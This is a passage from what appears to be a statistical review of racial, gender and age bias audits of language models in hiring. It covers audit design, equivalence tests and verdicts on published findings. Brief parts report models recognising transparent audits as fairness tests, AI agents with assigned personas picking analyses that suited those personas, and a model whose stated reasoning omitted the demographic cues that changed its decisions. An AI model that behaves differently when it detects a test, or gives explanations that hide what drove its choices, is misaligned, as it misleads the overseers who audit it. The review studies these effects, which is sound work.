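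Vohra and Ravikiran's placebo lists proved most useful for another purpose, checking whether the models detected that they were in a bias test. In a separate session, each model received one of its earlier requests and had to state the request's purpose, either by choosing from five options or in its own words.

| Profiles in the list | Names in the list | Tied ranks | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
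|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four racial or ethnic groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | One group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different | Four racial or ethnic groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different (placebo) | One group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question probably prompted models to pick the fairness-test answer, since they picked it slightly more often for lists with no racial contrast (last row) than for the disguised lists (70 percent). In their own words, they almost never described the disguised lists as fairness tests. Without the last row, the 70 percent would look like evidence that models usually recognize a disguised audit.

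The models recognised the transparent audits, in which one profile appears under four names. But they also tied every list in which identical candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. We can't tell whether they tied the racial lists because they recognised a test or because the profiles were identical and the instruction allowed ties. Either way, the ties don't show how the models would treat applicants with different qualifications, so we can estimate the ranking gap only from the disguised lists.

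### Balance the positions in a list

Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). If an audit always listed the White applicant first, this advantage would look like a racial gap larger than the penalty Lukk reported.

Shuffling removes this error on average, but a fixed schedule removes it exactly. Vohra and Ravikiran used Graeco-Latin squares, which balance two things at once. In the invented schedule below, the number gives the quality of the profile, with 1 the strongest:

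| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 2 |
| B | Black, 2 | White, 4 | Asian, 3 | Hispanic, 1 |
| C | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 1 | White, 2 | Black, 4 |
| D | Asian, 4 | Hispanic, 2 | Black, 1 | White, 3 |

Across the four lists, each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. The groups' averages can therefore be compared, even though no single list looks like a bias test.

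The first-place advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more than demographic group.

### Give every group the same documents

A balanced audit can become unbalanced when the auditor reruns only part of it. Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of the hiring ratings with two paraphrases of the instruction. Under the first, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points below White applicants (−0.42 to −0.22), which made it look as if the new wording had turned a slight advantage into a large disadvantage.

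The cause was the schedule that assigned names to résumés. If a schedule steps through 12 résumés and 40 names in parallel, for example, each résumé gets only ten of the names, because both numbers are multiples of four. In the rerun, a similar fault put Black names on weaker résumés. Under the original instruction, applications with Black names in this subsample averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39, while both groups averaged 3.18 in the full design.

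The raw averages under the first paraphrase were 3.01 and 3.43, a difference of −0.42. The same subsample had a difference of −0.43 under the original wording, so the paraphrase contributed almost nothing. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.06) for the first paraphrase and −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) for the second. They then reran the test with equal quotas of names for every application and got effects of 0.01 and −0.01.

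A random subsample of a matched design may have the same problem, so an auditor should compare the groups' average scores on the underlying documents before interpreting any subset. These scores can come from the original instruction or from versions without names.

### Correct for the number of tests

With 36 comparisons and no real gaps, an auditor who tests each at the 5 percent level can expect 1.8 significant results by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 84 percent.

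Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. The largest p-value that is at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points above White ones, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence from a single planned test. But with 36 tests, the first threshold is 0.0014, so this result remains significant only if other p-values are also very small.

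A gap that fails the correction isn't necessarily zero. In hiring, the rating gap favoured Black applicants in four of the five models, and the gap in lending was almost the same size. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage in ratings fits these data. In triage, the gap was only 0.003 points.

The correction also requires valid p-values. If the analysis treats thousands of calls about the same few names as independent, every p-value will be too small. In an audit of about two billion data points, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by averaging each entity's scores before testing, so the sample size is the number of entities.

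### Fix an equivalence margin beforehand

When a gap is not statistically significant, it may be close to zero, or the estimate may be too imprecise to tell. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases by checking whether the data rule out every gap beyond a chosen margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Both are significant at the 5 percent level when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

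Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's published effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The bounds below are the ends farthest from zero of the 90 percent intervals for the gap between Black and White applicants. The bounds for ratings in lending and triage follow from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Outcome | Bound | Margin | Rules out a gap as large as the margin? |
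|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Lending, rating | 0.07 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Triage, rating | 0.02 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking, original lists | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, ranking, with added lists | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

For rankings in lending and triage, the smallest gaps the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. Both are well above the margin, so the audit could miss a penalty of the published size in either domain.

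The result for hiring rankings needs two qualifications. First, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 lists per model after seeing that the original 150 were inconclusive. Collecting more data until a test succeeds can bias the result, but here the new lists alone give a bound of about 0.055, which is also inside the margin. Second, the margin comes from a penalty for Asian claimants, while the test compares Black and White applicants. The test rules out a gap of that size for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no clear ranking effect, but it does not show whether Asian applicants face one in hiring.

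The hiring ratings show that a gap can be both detectable and small enough to count as equivalent to zero. The hiring gap's 95 percent interval, taken alone, excludes zero, and its 90 percent interval lies inside the equivalence margin. The gap is probably positive and probably smaller than Lukk's.

An equivalence margin taken from an earlier study can test whether that study's effect recurs, but not whether a smaller effect is harmless. An employer would do better to set the margin at the smallest gap that would change an unacceptable number of decisions. It has to set a separate margin for each outcome. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but the first of its two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid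 decisions.

### Check what the bounds leave out

An equivalence result can fail if the interval leaves out a source of variation. Let M be the margin, g the size of the gap and s its standard error. The result holds as long as the omitted standard error stays below:

√[((M − g)/1.645)² − s²]

The main ratings used a single instruction, so a standard deviation of 0.012 points between acceptable wordings would be enough to undo the hiring rating result as a claim across wordings. For the hiring rankings with the added lists, the corresponding figure is 0.024 positions. Both are small. Vohra and Ravikiran tested only two paraphrases, in hiring alone, and the intervals for their effects reach 0.07 points in either direction. That is too little information to estimate the gap-by-prompt variance or to show that it is small enough.

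Each domain also had only 12 profiles. The main regression lets profiles differ in average score but not in the size of the gap, so its interval leaves out part of the variance in the gap formula. Leaving out any one profile changed no main comparison by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so a single odd profile is unlikely to have produced the result, but a different set of 12 might still give a different one.

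The study also doesn't estimate variance between runs. Independent noise in each call already widens the intervals because it adds to the scatter of the scores, but the intervals don't reflect changes that affect many calls together, such as a provider's update. Two of the services introduced randomness that Vohra and Ravikiran could not control. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and switching it on in two of them reduced the hiring rating gap from 0.075 to 0.009 points. That test was exploratory, but an employer that uses reasoning models should audit them with reasoning switched on.

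### Plot every defensible configuration

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the auditor's choices. The auditor estimates the gap under every defensible combination of model, wording, cue, format and data-cleaning rule, then plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their intervals. Marks beneath each estimate show which choices produced it. If the lowest estimates all come from one model, the negative results depend on that model. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws such curves for ten published papers and marks the three choices that most often overturned each result.

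In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an audit of deception by chatbots. GPT-5.5 complied with their rules in 82 percent of 120 conversations. Regenerating the conversations under the same settings gave compliance rates of 82 to 87 percent. Keeping the original conversations and changing only the judge model gave rates of 80 to 95 percent.

In a bias audit, a judge's overall strictness would have little effect on the gap between groups. But the choice of judge also changed the differences between systems. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 18 points when GPT-5.5 was the judge and trailed it by 17 when Opus was. Fogliato and colleagues therefore advise against treating a difference as decisive if it is smaller than the change caused by switching from one reasonable specification to another.

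The curve covers only the choices the auditor includes, which in Keita and colleagues' salary audit were all about data processing. The proportion of estimates above zero isn't a p-value, because the estimates share documents and an auditor can add any number of near-identical wordings. The auditor still needs the random-slope model to calculate the interval, but can use the curve to help find which choice matters.

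### Choose the configuration before seeing the results

An auditor who tries several configurations and publishes only one can report a gap even when the average gap is zero. If the gap varies across wordings around a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the largest gap from ten wordings will average about 0.09 points, even with unlimited documents. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who submitted ten variants to a benchmark and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut the gain by 46 percent.

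An auditor may select results unintentionally by stopping once a result seems right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Agents with opposing personas tried different analyses, then selected results that suited their personas.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, either in statistical significance or in the direction of a significant difference.

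The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31 percent for the best models. This is the average risk when choosing one reasonable configuration at random, with equal weight on hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3 percent for false positives, 31.7 percent for missed differences and 4.3 percent for reversed ones. Adding the three and dividing by two gives 31.2 percent.

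The share of hypotheses that at least one combination of model and prompt got wrong was far higher. Of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, 94.4 percent showed a significant difference under at least one combination. Where the human labels did differ, at least one combination missed the difference for 98.1 percent of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3 percent. With only the seven best models, the rates were still 69.7 percent for false positives and 68.1 percent for missed differences.

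These rates don't transfer directly to bias audits. Baumann and colleagues used models that are now old and studied labels for different texts, so errors did not cancel within matched pairs. They also treated the human labels as correct and compared whether results were statistically significant, which a tiny change can alter near the threshold. The risk was highest there, approaching 70 percent when the p-value from the human labels was close to 0.05. However, auditors have a similar freedom to choose configurations, and they usually have no human result that would expose a bad choice.

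The remedy is to register the models, wordings, exclusions and main test before the audit, and to report every configuration. An auditor can develop the prompt on pilot documents, then run the registered analysis on new ones. A stricter option is to reserve the final test for a model not yet released.

### A reporting checklist

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, set out 14 items that won more than two thirds of the votes in a panel of 80 experts. They include the exact model version, prompts, settings, human validation and processing of outputs. Comparison with other models and assessment of bias are only optional items, so a bias audit needs a longer list:

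1. State which models, wordings and kinds of document the claim covers, and which facets are fixed.
2. Give model versions, access dates and settings, and print every prompt in full.
3. List the names or other cues, the rule for assigning them, and the numbers of distinct documents, names, wordings and runs.
4. Report the gap in points, its interval, the sources of variation in that interval, and the spread across models and wordings.
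5. Report the planted and recovered disparities, the placebo gap and the effect of list position.
6. Compare the groups' underlying documents in every subsample.
7. Give the number of planned tests, the correction and all the results.
8. State the equivalence margin, the reason for it and when the auditor fixed it.
9. Count unusable replies by group and wording.
10. Disclose every configuration tried and every change made after seeing results.
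11. Release the documents, raw replies and code, and declare funding and free access to models.

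## Which findings about hiring survive

Few published hiring audits would satisfy that checklist, but most report enough detail to judge how widely their results apply. The verdicts below are on individual claims rather than whole studies, because the same data can support a claim about one model without testing a claim about language models in general.

| Verdict | When a finding earns it |
|---|---|
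| Holds across the facets tested | The auditor varied facets that the claim covers, and the gap kept its direction |
| Holds under one configuration, otherwise untested | The gap is clear, but the auditor used only one condition of a facet that the claim covers |
| Depends on configuration | A reasonable change of prompt, format, names, documents or model removed the gap, reversed it or changed its size several times over |
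| Failed to replicate | A repeat that was precise enough to detect the original gap did not find it |

A finding that holds across every model tested may still fail under another prompt. If two audits used different documents and prompts, opposite results show that the answer depends on the configuration, not that a replication failed. They usually don't show which part of the configuration made the difference.

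### Fourteen models under one prompt

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applicants, four pairs for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings. A positive gap in the table means White names got more callbacks. The last column, calculated with the tipping-point formula, shows the standard deviation between prompts, in percentage points, at which the gap could no longer be distinguished from zero.

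| Model | Callback rate | Gap, points | 95% interval | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 | Not significant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 | Not significant |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to 0.27 | Not significant |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 | Not significant |
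| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 0.80 |
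| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1.51 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. All 13 later models had gaps in the opposite direction. Nine of these gaps were statistically significant, and seven remained so after a correction for 14 tests. If reasonable changes to the prompt typically moved GPT-3.5's gap by 1.1 points, its preference for White names would no longer be clear across prompts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, typical shifts of a third of a point would be enough to make the gap unclear, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash almost any variation would be. Gao and colleagues used one prompt at temperature zero, so their data can't be used to estimate how much the gaps vary across prompts.

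Agreement among 13 models can't replace testing a second prompt. Each model's gap includes b(q), the shift that a prompt's wording causes, which is the same for every model. If the instruction to act as a human-resources manager made every model favor minority applicants more, all 13 gaps would shift in the same direction, and adding a fourteenth model wouldn't remove that shift.

The 13 later gaps average −0.79 points, with a standard deviation of 0.79. If we treat the models as a sample, the 95 percent interval for their average under this prompt is −1.27 to −0.31. If the shared shift had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, we could no longer distinguish the average from zero. Even if we tested an unlimited number of further models, a standard deviation of 0.40 would have the same effect.

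Spreading the 24,024 pairs over ten wordings would have raised the tipping point for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.33 to about 1.05 without any extra calls.

The intervals also leave out variation between names. The audit draws on Kline and colleagues' list, which has 38 first names for each race. If callback rates differed between names of the same race with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, that alone would make the gap in Claude Haiku 4.5 statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues could check whether the variation is that large from the answers they already have.

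Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when callback rates run from 13 to 91 percent. Gemma 4 gave the two applicants different answers in 547 pairs, and 65 percent of those favoured the Black applicant. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, and 60 percent favoured the Black applicant. Llama's gap is more than four times as large because it gave different answers more often, even though a slightly smaller share of them favoured the Black applicant.

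GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of applicants in the comparison by race and 45 percent in the comparison by gender, although Gao and colleagues describe the prompt as constant. Something other than the names must have changed, but they don't say what.

### One model from 2023

Gao and colleagues present the change of sign as a reversal between generations of models, but their earlier generation consists of GPT-3.5 alone. Subtracting the later models' average from GPT-3.5's gap cancels any shift that the prompt causes in every model, so the difference of 2.9 points is more reliable than either number by itself. The difference could still reflect an unusual reaction by GPT-3.5 to this prompt, and we can't infer from it what other models of that year would have done.

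The claim that models which favour White names also tend to favour men depends on GPT-3.5 as well. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is 0.31 across all 13 models, but −0.07 when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including some of the missing ones. Six of the eight were released before 2024. The researchers obtained real applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, wrote a summary, and rated the candidate from 1 to 5. The researchers changed names, pronouns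 and other signs of identity to make eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two genders.

The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, though the gaps were smaller in the two Mistral models. GPT-3.5 favoured female and minority applicants about as much as the average for these models, although it favoured White and male names in the other audit.

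Gaebler and colleagues also varied the prompt, but only for GPT-3.5. They tried paraphrases written by another model, dropped the request for a summary, and told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They also removed the interview transcript and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted every time, so the finding for GPT-3.5 and these applications holds across the prompts tested. The published intervals account for variation between applications but not between prompts.

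GPT-3.5's preference for White names therefore depends on configuration. The two audits differ in documents, names, response format and possibly the model version, so we can't tell which difference reversed the gap. Response format is a plausible cause, because a yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold inside the model that an auditor can't see, and that threshold may affect which group does better. When Gaebler and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but White applicants did better if a 4 was enough. Those estimates are imprecise, and the real applicants differed in qualifications as well as race.

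Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested that explanation more directly by comparing ten openly downloadable models before and after post-training. On average, post-training raised the callback rate for Black applicants by 1.5 points relative to White applicants. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average change is about zero. Five of the ten models already favoured Black names significantly before post-training. The explanation may be right for OpenAI's models, but it doesn't fit most of these ten.

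### Company details and instructions against bias

Audits often give a model little more than a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, when the prompt described Meta and the model answered yes or no.

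| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reminder of the law | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Emphatic warning of legal consequences | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Long statement of principles | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| Average | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Average without company details | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

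All 12 gaps favour Black applicants, as do all 16 from four smaller open models. The published intervals pool the error within each instruction and leave out the spread between instructions. Intervals computed from that spread instead, with three degrees of freedom, are 5.8 to 12.0 points for Claude, 3.6 to 13.3 for Gemini and 0.7 to 12.4 for GPT-4o. All three still favour Black applicants, although GPT-4o's only narrowly excludes zero.

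These standard deviations are the closest estimates of gap-by-prompt variance in the hiring literature, but they are rough. Each gap is estimated from 240 pairs and has a standard error of around two points, so chance could explain most of the spread in Claude's gaps. The four instructions also differ in content. One tells the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups, while another tells it only to question arbitrary requirements. Neutral paraphrases would probably change the gap less.

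Even so, they give some idea of whether Gao and colleagues' results might hold. The spread was 22 percent of the average gap in Claude, 36 percent in Gemini and 56 percent in GPT-4o. The tipping points for GPT-3.5 and the seven clearest later gaps lie between 46 and 50 percent of the gap. All eight results would therefore stand if the spread across prompts were proportionally as large as in Claude or Gemini, but none would if it were as large as in GPT-4o.

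The gap depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average gap with Meta's description fell to 0.1 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks describe this as no measurable bias, but GPT-4o's gap still favoured Black applicants under all four instructions. Telling the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought the gap back to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

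The company details also made the models stricter, which can by itself change a gap in percentage points, but strictness doesn't fully explain the change. Under the brief legal reminder, the odds ratio for Black applicants getting an interview from Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1.03 to 1.59 when company details were added.

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps. When they deleted that language, the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, and so did using colleges instead of names to signal race. In the college test, four open models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over applicants affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. That result is harder to interpret because a college conveys prestige as well as race.

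An employer could not have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Black applicants gain when the prompt describes a company, and this holds across the instructions, companies and models tested. The size of the gain depends on the configuration. All the résumés came from information technology, and the prompts contained no detailed job description, so the result may not carry over to other work.

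### Embedding models and the choice of names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported a much-cited result in the opposite direction in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three embedding models to rank 554 résumés by similarity to 571 job descriptions. The models significantly favored White names in 85.1 percent of the tests and women's names in only 11.1 percent. In some comparisons, they ranked other groups above Black men every time.

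Those percentages show how many tests were significant, not how large the gaps were. With more than three million comparisons, even a very small difference in similarity can be significant. The tests also aren't independent. All three models derive from Mistral 7B, one of them is a further-trained version of another, and the ten instructions differed only in near-synonyms, such as "job posting" for "job profile".

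The choice of names matters more. Some first names are much more common in text than others, and embedding models respond to frequency as well as to race. Wilson and Caliskan built two sets of White names, one that exactly matched the frequencies of the Black names and one in which the White names were more frequent, in proportion to the population. Switching sets could change which race won most of the comparisons. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2 percent.

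The preference for White names therefore depends on configuration and on whether the names are matched for how common they are. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. Real White applicants have more common names on average, so an employer may care about the unmatched comparison, but a researcher who wants to isolate race needs the matched one. Either way, the result comes from a small group of older ranking models and doesn't predict how a current chatbot will score a résumé.

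### Forced choices between equal candidates

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between two equally qualified candidates whose résumés were worded differently. Names, or awards from groups such as a professional association for Black workers, signalled race and gender. When the models had to pick someone, most picked White men least often, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly.

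The results were similar under three versions of the prompts, a consistency that has not been shown in most hiring audits, but they varied by job and model. The differences shrank or reversed for a sales position that required German, perhaps because a White name makes fluent German seem more likely.

When Castleman and colleagues let the models decline to choose, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined for 99 percent of the equal pairs of software engineers and GPT-5 for 98 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 18 percent. For Gemini and GPT-5, the forced-choice figures therefore measure only which candidate they prefer when they can't declare a tie. An employer would rarely see that preference in a system that allows ties, but would see it often in one that requires a full ranking.

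### Scores for Black men

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) considers Black men and Black women separately. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the same pattern in several models, and Karvonen and Marks put the differences at 1 to 2 percent.

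Other audits with other prompts have also found that models score women higher or select them more often. This was true of most of the models Gao and colleagues tested and all eight that Gaebler and colleagues tested. The penalty for Black men has less support. Bone and colleagues estimated the effect of a Black name separately for men under 35. After post-training, six of their ten models chose young Black men significantly more often than young White men, and none chose them significantly less often. The studies used different models, documents and response formats, so the newer result doesn't refute the older one, but it does mean that the penalty depends on configuration.

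### Older applicants

Age produced the most consistent gap of any attribute in these audits. In Bone and colleagues' main test, a model chose which of two applicants to interview for a job in one of 76 occupations. One applicant stayed the same. The other appeared in eight versions, which varied the name to signal race and gender and the graduation year to imply an age under 35 or over 45. The researchers ran each version 20 times, listing the altered applicant first in half of the runs.

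After post-training, all ten models chose the older version significantly less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, with an average of about 5.5. Treating the ten models as a sample of similar ones gives an interval of roughly 2.6 to 8.4 points for that average. A shared shift between prompts would need a standard deviation of about 2.5 points to undo the average, far more than it would need to undo any of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues report.

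Much of the gap seems to arise in post-training, which lowered the callback rate for older applicants by a further 3.6 points. The published standard error of 0.2 points covers variation between job scenarios in these ten models. But allowing for differences between models widens the interval to roughly 1 to 6 points, because the change was negative in eight models and slightly positive in two. Bone and colleagues examined the intermediate stages only for OLMo 3, whose gap grew from 5 to 10 points during training on example answers and hardly changed after that.

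Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment in a different response format, with the model rating one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training again lowered older applicants' scores, by 0.075 points. The age penalty therefore holds across the models, occupations and formats tested. Nobody has yet varied the wording within either format.

The profiles listed a job title, a degree, a few skills and a graduation year, but no work history. An applicant who graduated in 1996 and holds the same title as someone who graduated in 2015 might therefore look as if their career had stalled. If the models reacted to that, a full résumé showing 25 years of progress could shrink the gap. A test with complete résumés would show whether it does.

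The study's figures on race are based on about 500 names per group, but these are combinations of 19 first names and 26 surnames, so the sample size for anything a first name conveys is 19. Gao and colleagues used the same list of names, so an oddity of the list could explain part of why both audits find small advantages for Black names in recent models. Several of the list's White surnames, such as Stoltzfus and Yoder, are typical of Amish families, and a model may have particular associations with them.

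The paper's second question, which its title refers to, is whether biases shared by many models shut the same people out everywhere. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the competitor. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it, mainly because the models came to agree about qualifications. It was 20.1 percent among older applicants and 14.5 percent among younger ones. Older applicants were also excluded more often in the second format, but there the share was between 47 and 55 percent. The level of exclusion therefore depends on the format and the threshold, and only the difference between age groups seems to generalise.

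### Newer models

Much of this evidence is about models that employers now have little reason to use, such as GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and embedding models from 2024. These results matter mainly as a record of how models behaved then. The audits assessed here don't include the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the autumn of 2026.

Two audits used more recent models. In Vohra and Ravikiran's, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the hiring gap between Black and White applicants was below a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Roy and colleagues tested four open models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They made 80 versions of each résumé, 40 with men's first names and 40 with women's. Some versions had surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and the rest had other surnames.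 The models' scores, which ranged from 0 to 100, were not significantly associated with the type of surname.

That result alone doesn't establish equal treatment, and Roy and colleagues report some large differences in single cases. GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of a weakened software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other cases ran in the opposite direction, and a search through thousands of scores will always turn up extremes, so these differences don't establish a group gap, though they would still matter to the applicant who got the 55.

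The order of candidates had a much clearer effect. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés far more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked the weaker résumé more than half the time. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped candidates. The direction of the order effect evidently depends on the model or the format, so an auditor can't correct for it with a figure from another study.

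### The verdicts

Only one of these findings has failed to replicate in the strict sense, and the researchers who obtained it found the error themselves. The other studies differ too much for any of them to count as a replication of another.

| Finding | Facets varied | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 favours White names (Gao and colleagues) | Postings, names | Depends on configuration: reversed in Gaebler and colleagues' audit | The same gap under several prompts and both sets of documents |
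| Models since 2024 favour Black names slightly or not at all (Gao and colleagues) | Postings, names, models | Holds under one configuration, otherwise untested | A shared spread between prompts above 0.34 points |
| Hiring bias reversed between generations (Gao and colleagues) | Postings, names, later models | Depends on configuration | Several models from 2023, each under several prompts |
| Women and minority applicants for teaching jobs score higher (Gaebler and colleagues) | Applications, models; prompts for GPT-3.5 only | Holds across the facets tested | A different result from new prompts in the other seven models |
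| Embedding models prefer White names (Wilson and Caliskan) | Résumés, jobs, names, near-identical instructions | Depends on configuration: the matching of names | The same direction under both ways of matching |
| Black men score lower (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*) | Résumés, names, models | Depends on configuration | The same penalty in current models under several prompts |
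| Black applicants gain when the prompt describes a company (Karvonen and Marks) | Instructions, companies, cues, formats, models | Direction holds across the facets tested; size depends on configuration | Other occupations, or full job descriptions |
| Models choose White men least often (Castleman and colleagues) | Jobs, cues, prompts, models | Depends on configuration: the job and the model | The same direction across a wider range of jobs |
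| Models choose older applicants less often (Bone and colleagues) | Occupations, names, runs, two formats, models | Holds across the facets tested | Full work histories, or a spread between prompts above 2.5 points |
| No gap for Indian caste surnames (Roy and colleagues) | Jobs, résumés, names, runs, models | Not significant under one configuration; equal treatment not established | An equivalence test |
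| Hiring ratings differ little between Black and White applicants (Vohra and Ravikiran) | Profiles, names, models | Holds under one configuration, otherwise untested | A spread between wordings above 0.012 points |
| A reworded instruction puts Black applicants 0.32 points behind (Vohra and Ravikiran's first rerun) | Wording | Failed to replicate | Nothing: unbalanced names explain it |
| Male versions of a résumé get higher salary estimates (Keita and colleagues) | Résumés, names, roles, models | Holds across the facets tested, for names and descriptions combined | Descriptions that human raters have checked |
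| Hispanic men get the fewest acceptance emails (An, Acquaye and colleagues) | Names, jobs, qualifications, phrasings, models | Depends on configuration: the stated qualification | Results for each phrasing separately |
| GPT-4o favours Black names on agricultural résumés (Wen and colleagues) | Résumés, models | Depends on configuration: reversed on human-resources résumés | Many more ratings for each group |
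| Chinese and Caucasian candidates score above Malay and Tamil ones (*Small Changes, Big Impact*) | Résumés, models, near-identical prompts | Holds across the facets tested | Larger changes of wording |
| Changing the race or gender of a name reorders a shortlist (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant) | Résumés, names, models | Holds across the facets tested, but swaps within a group do about as much | A consistent direction in the changes |

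## Which findings about essay scoring and medical advice survive

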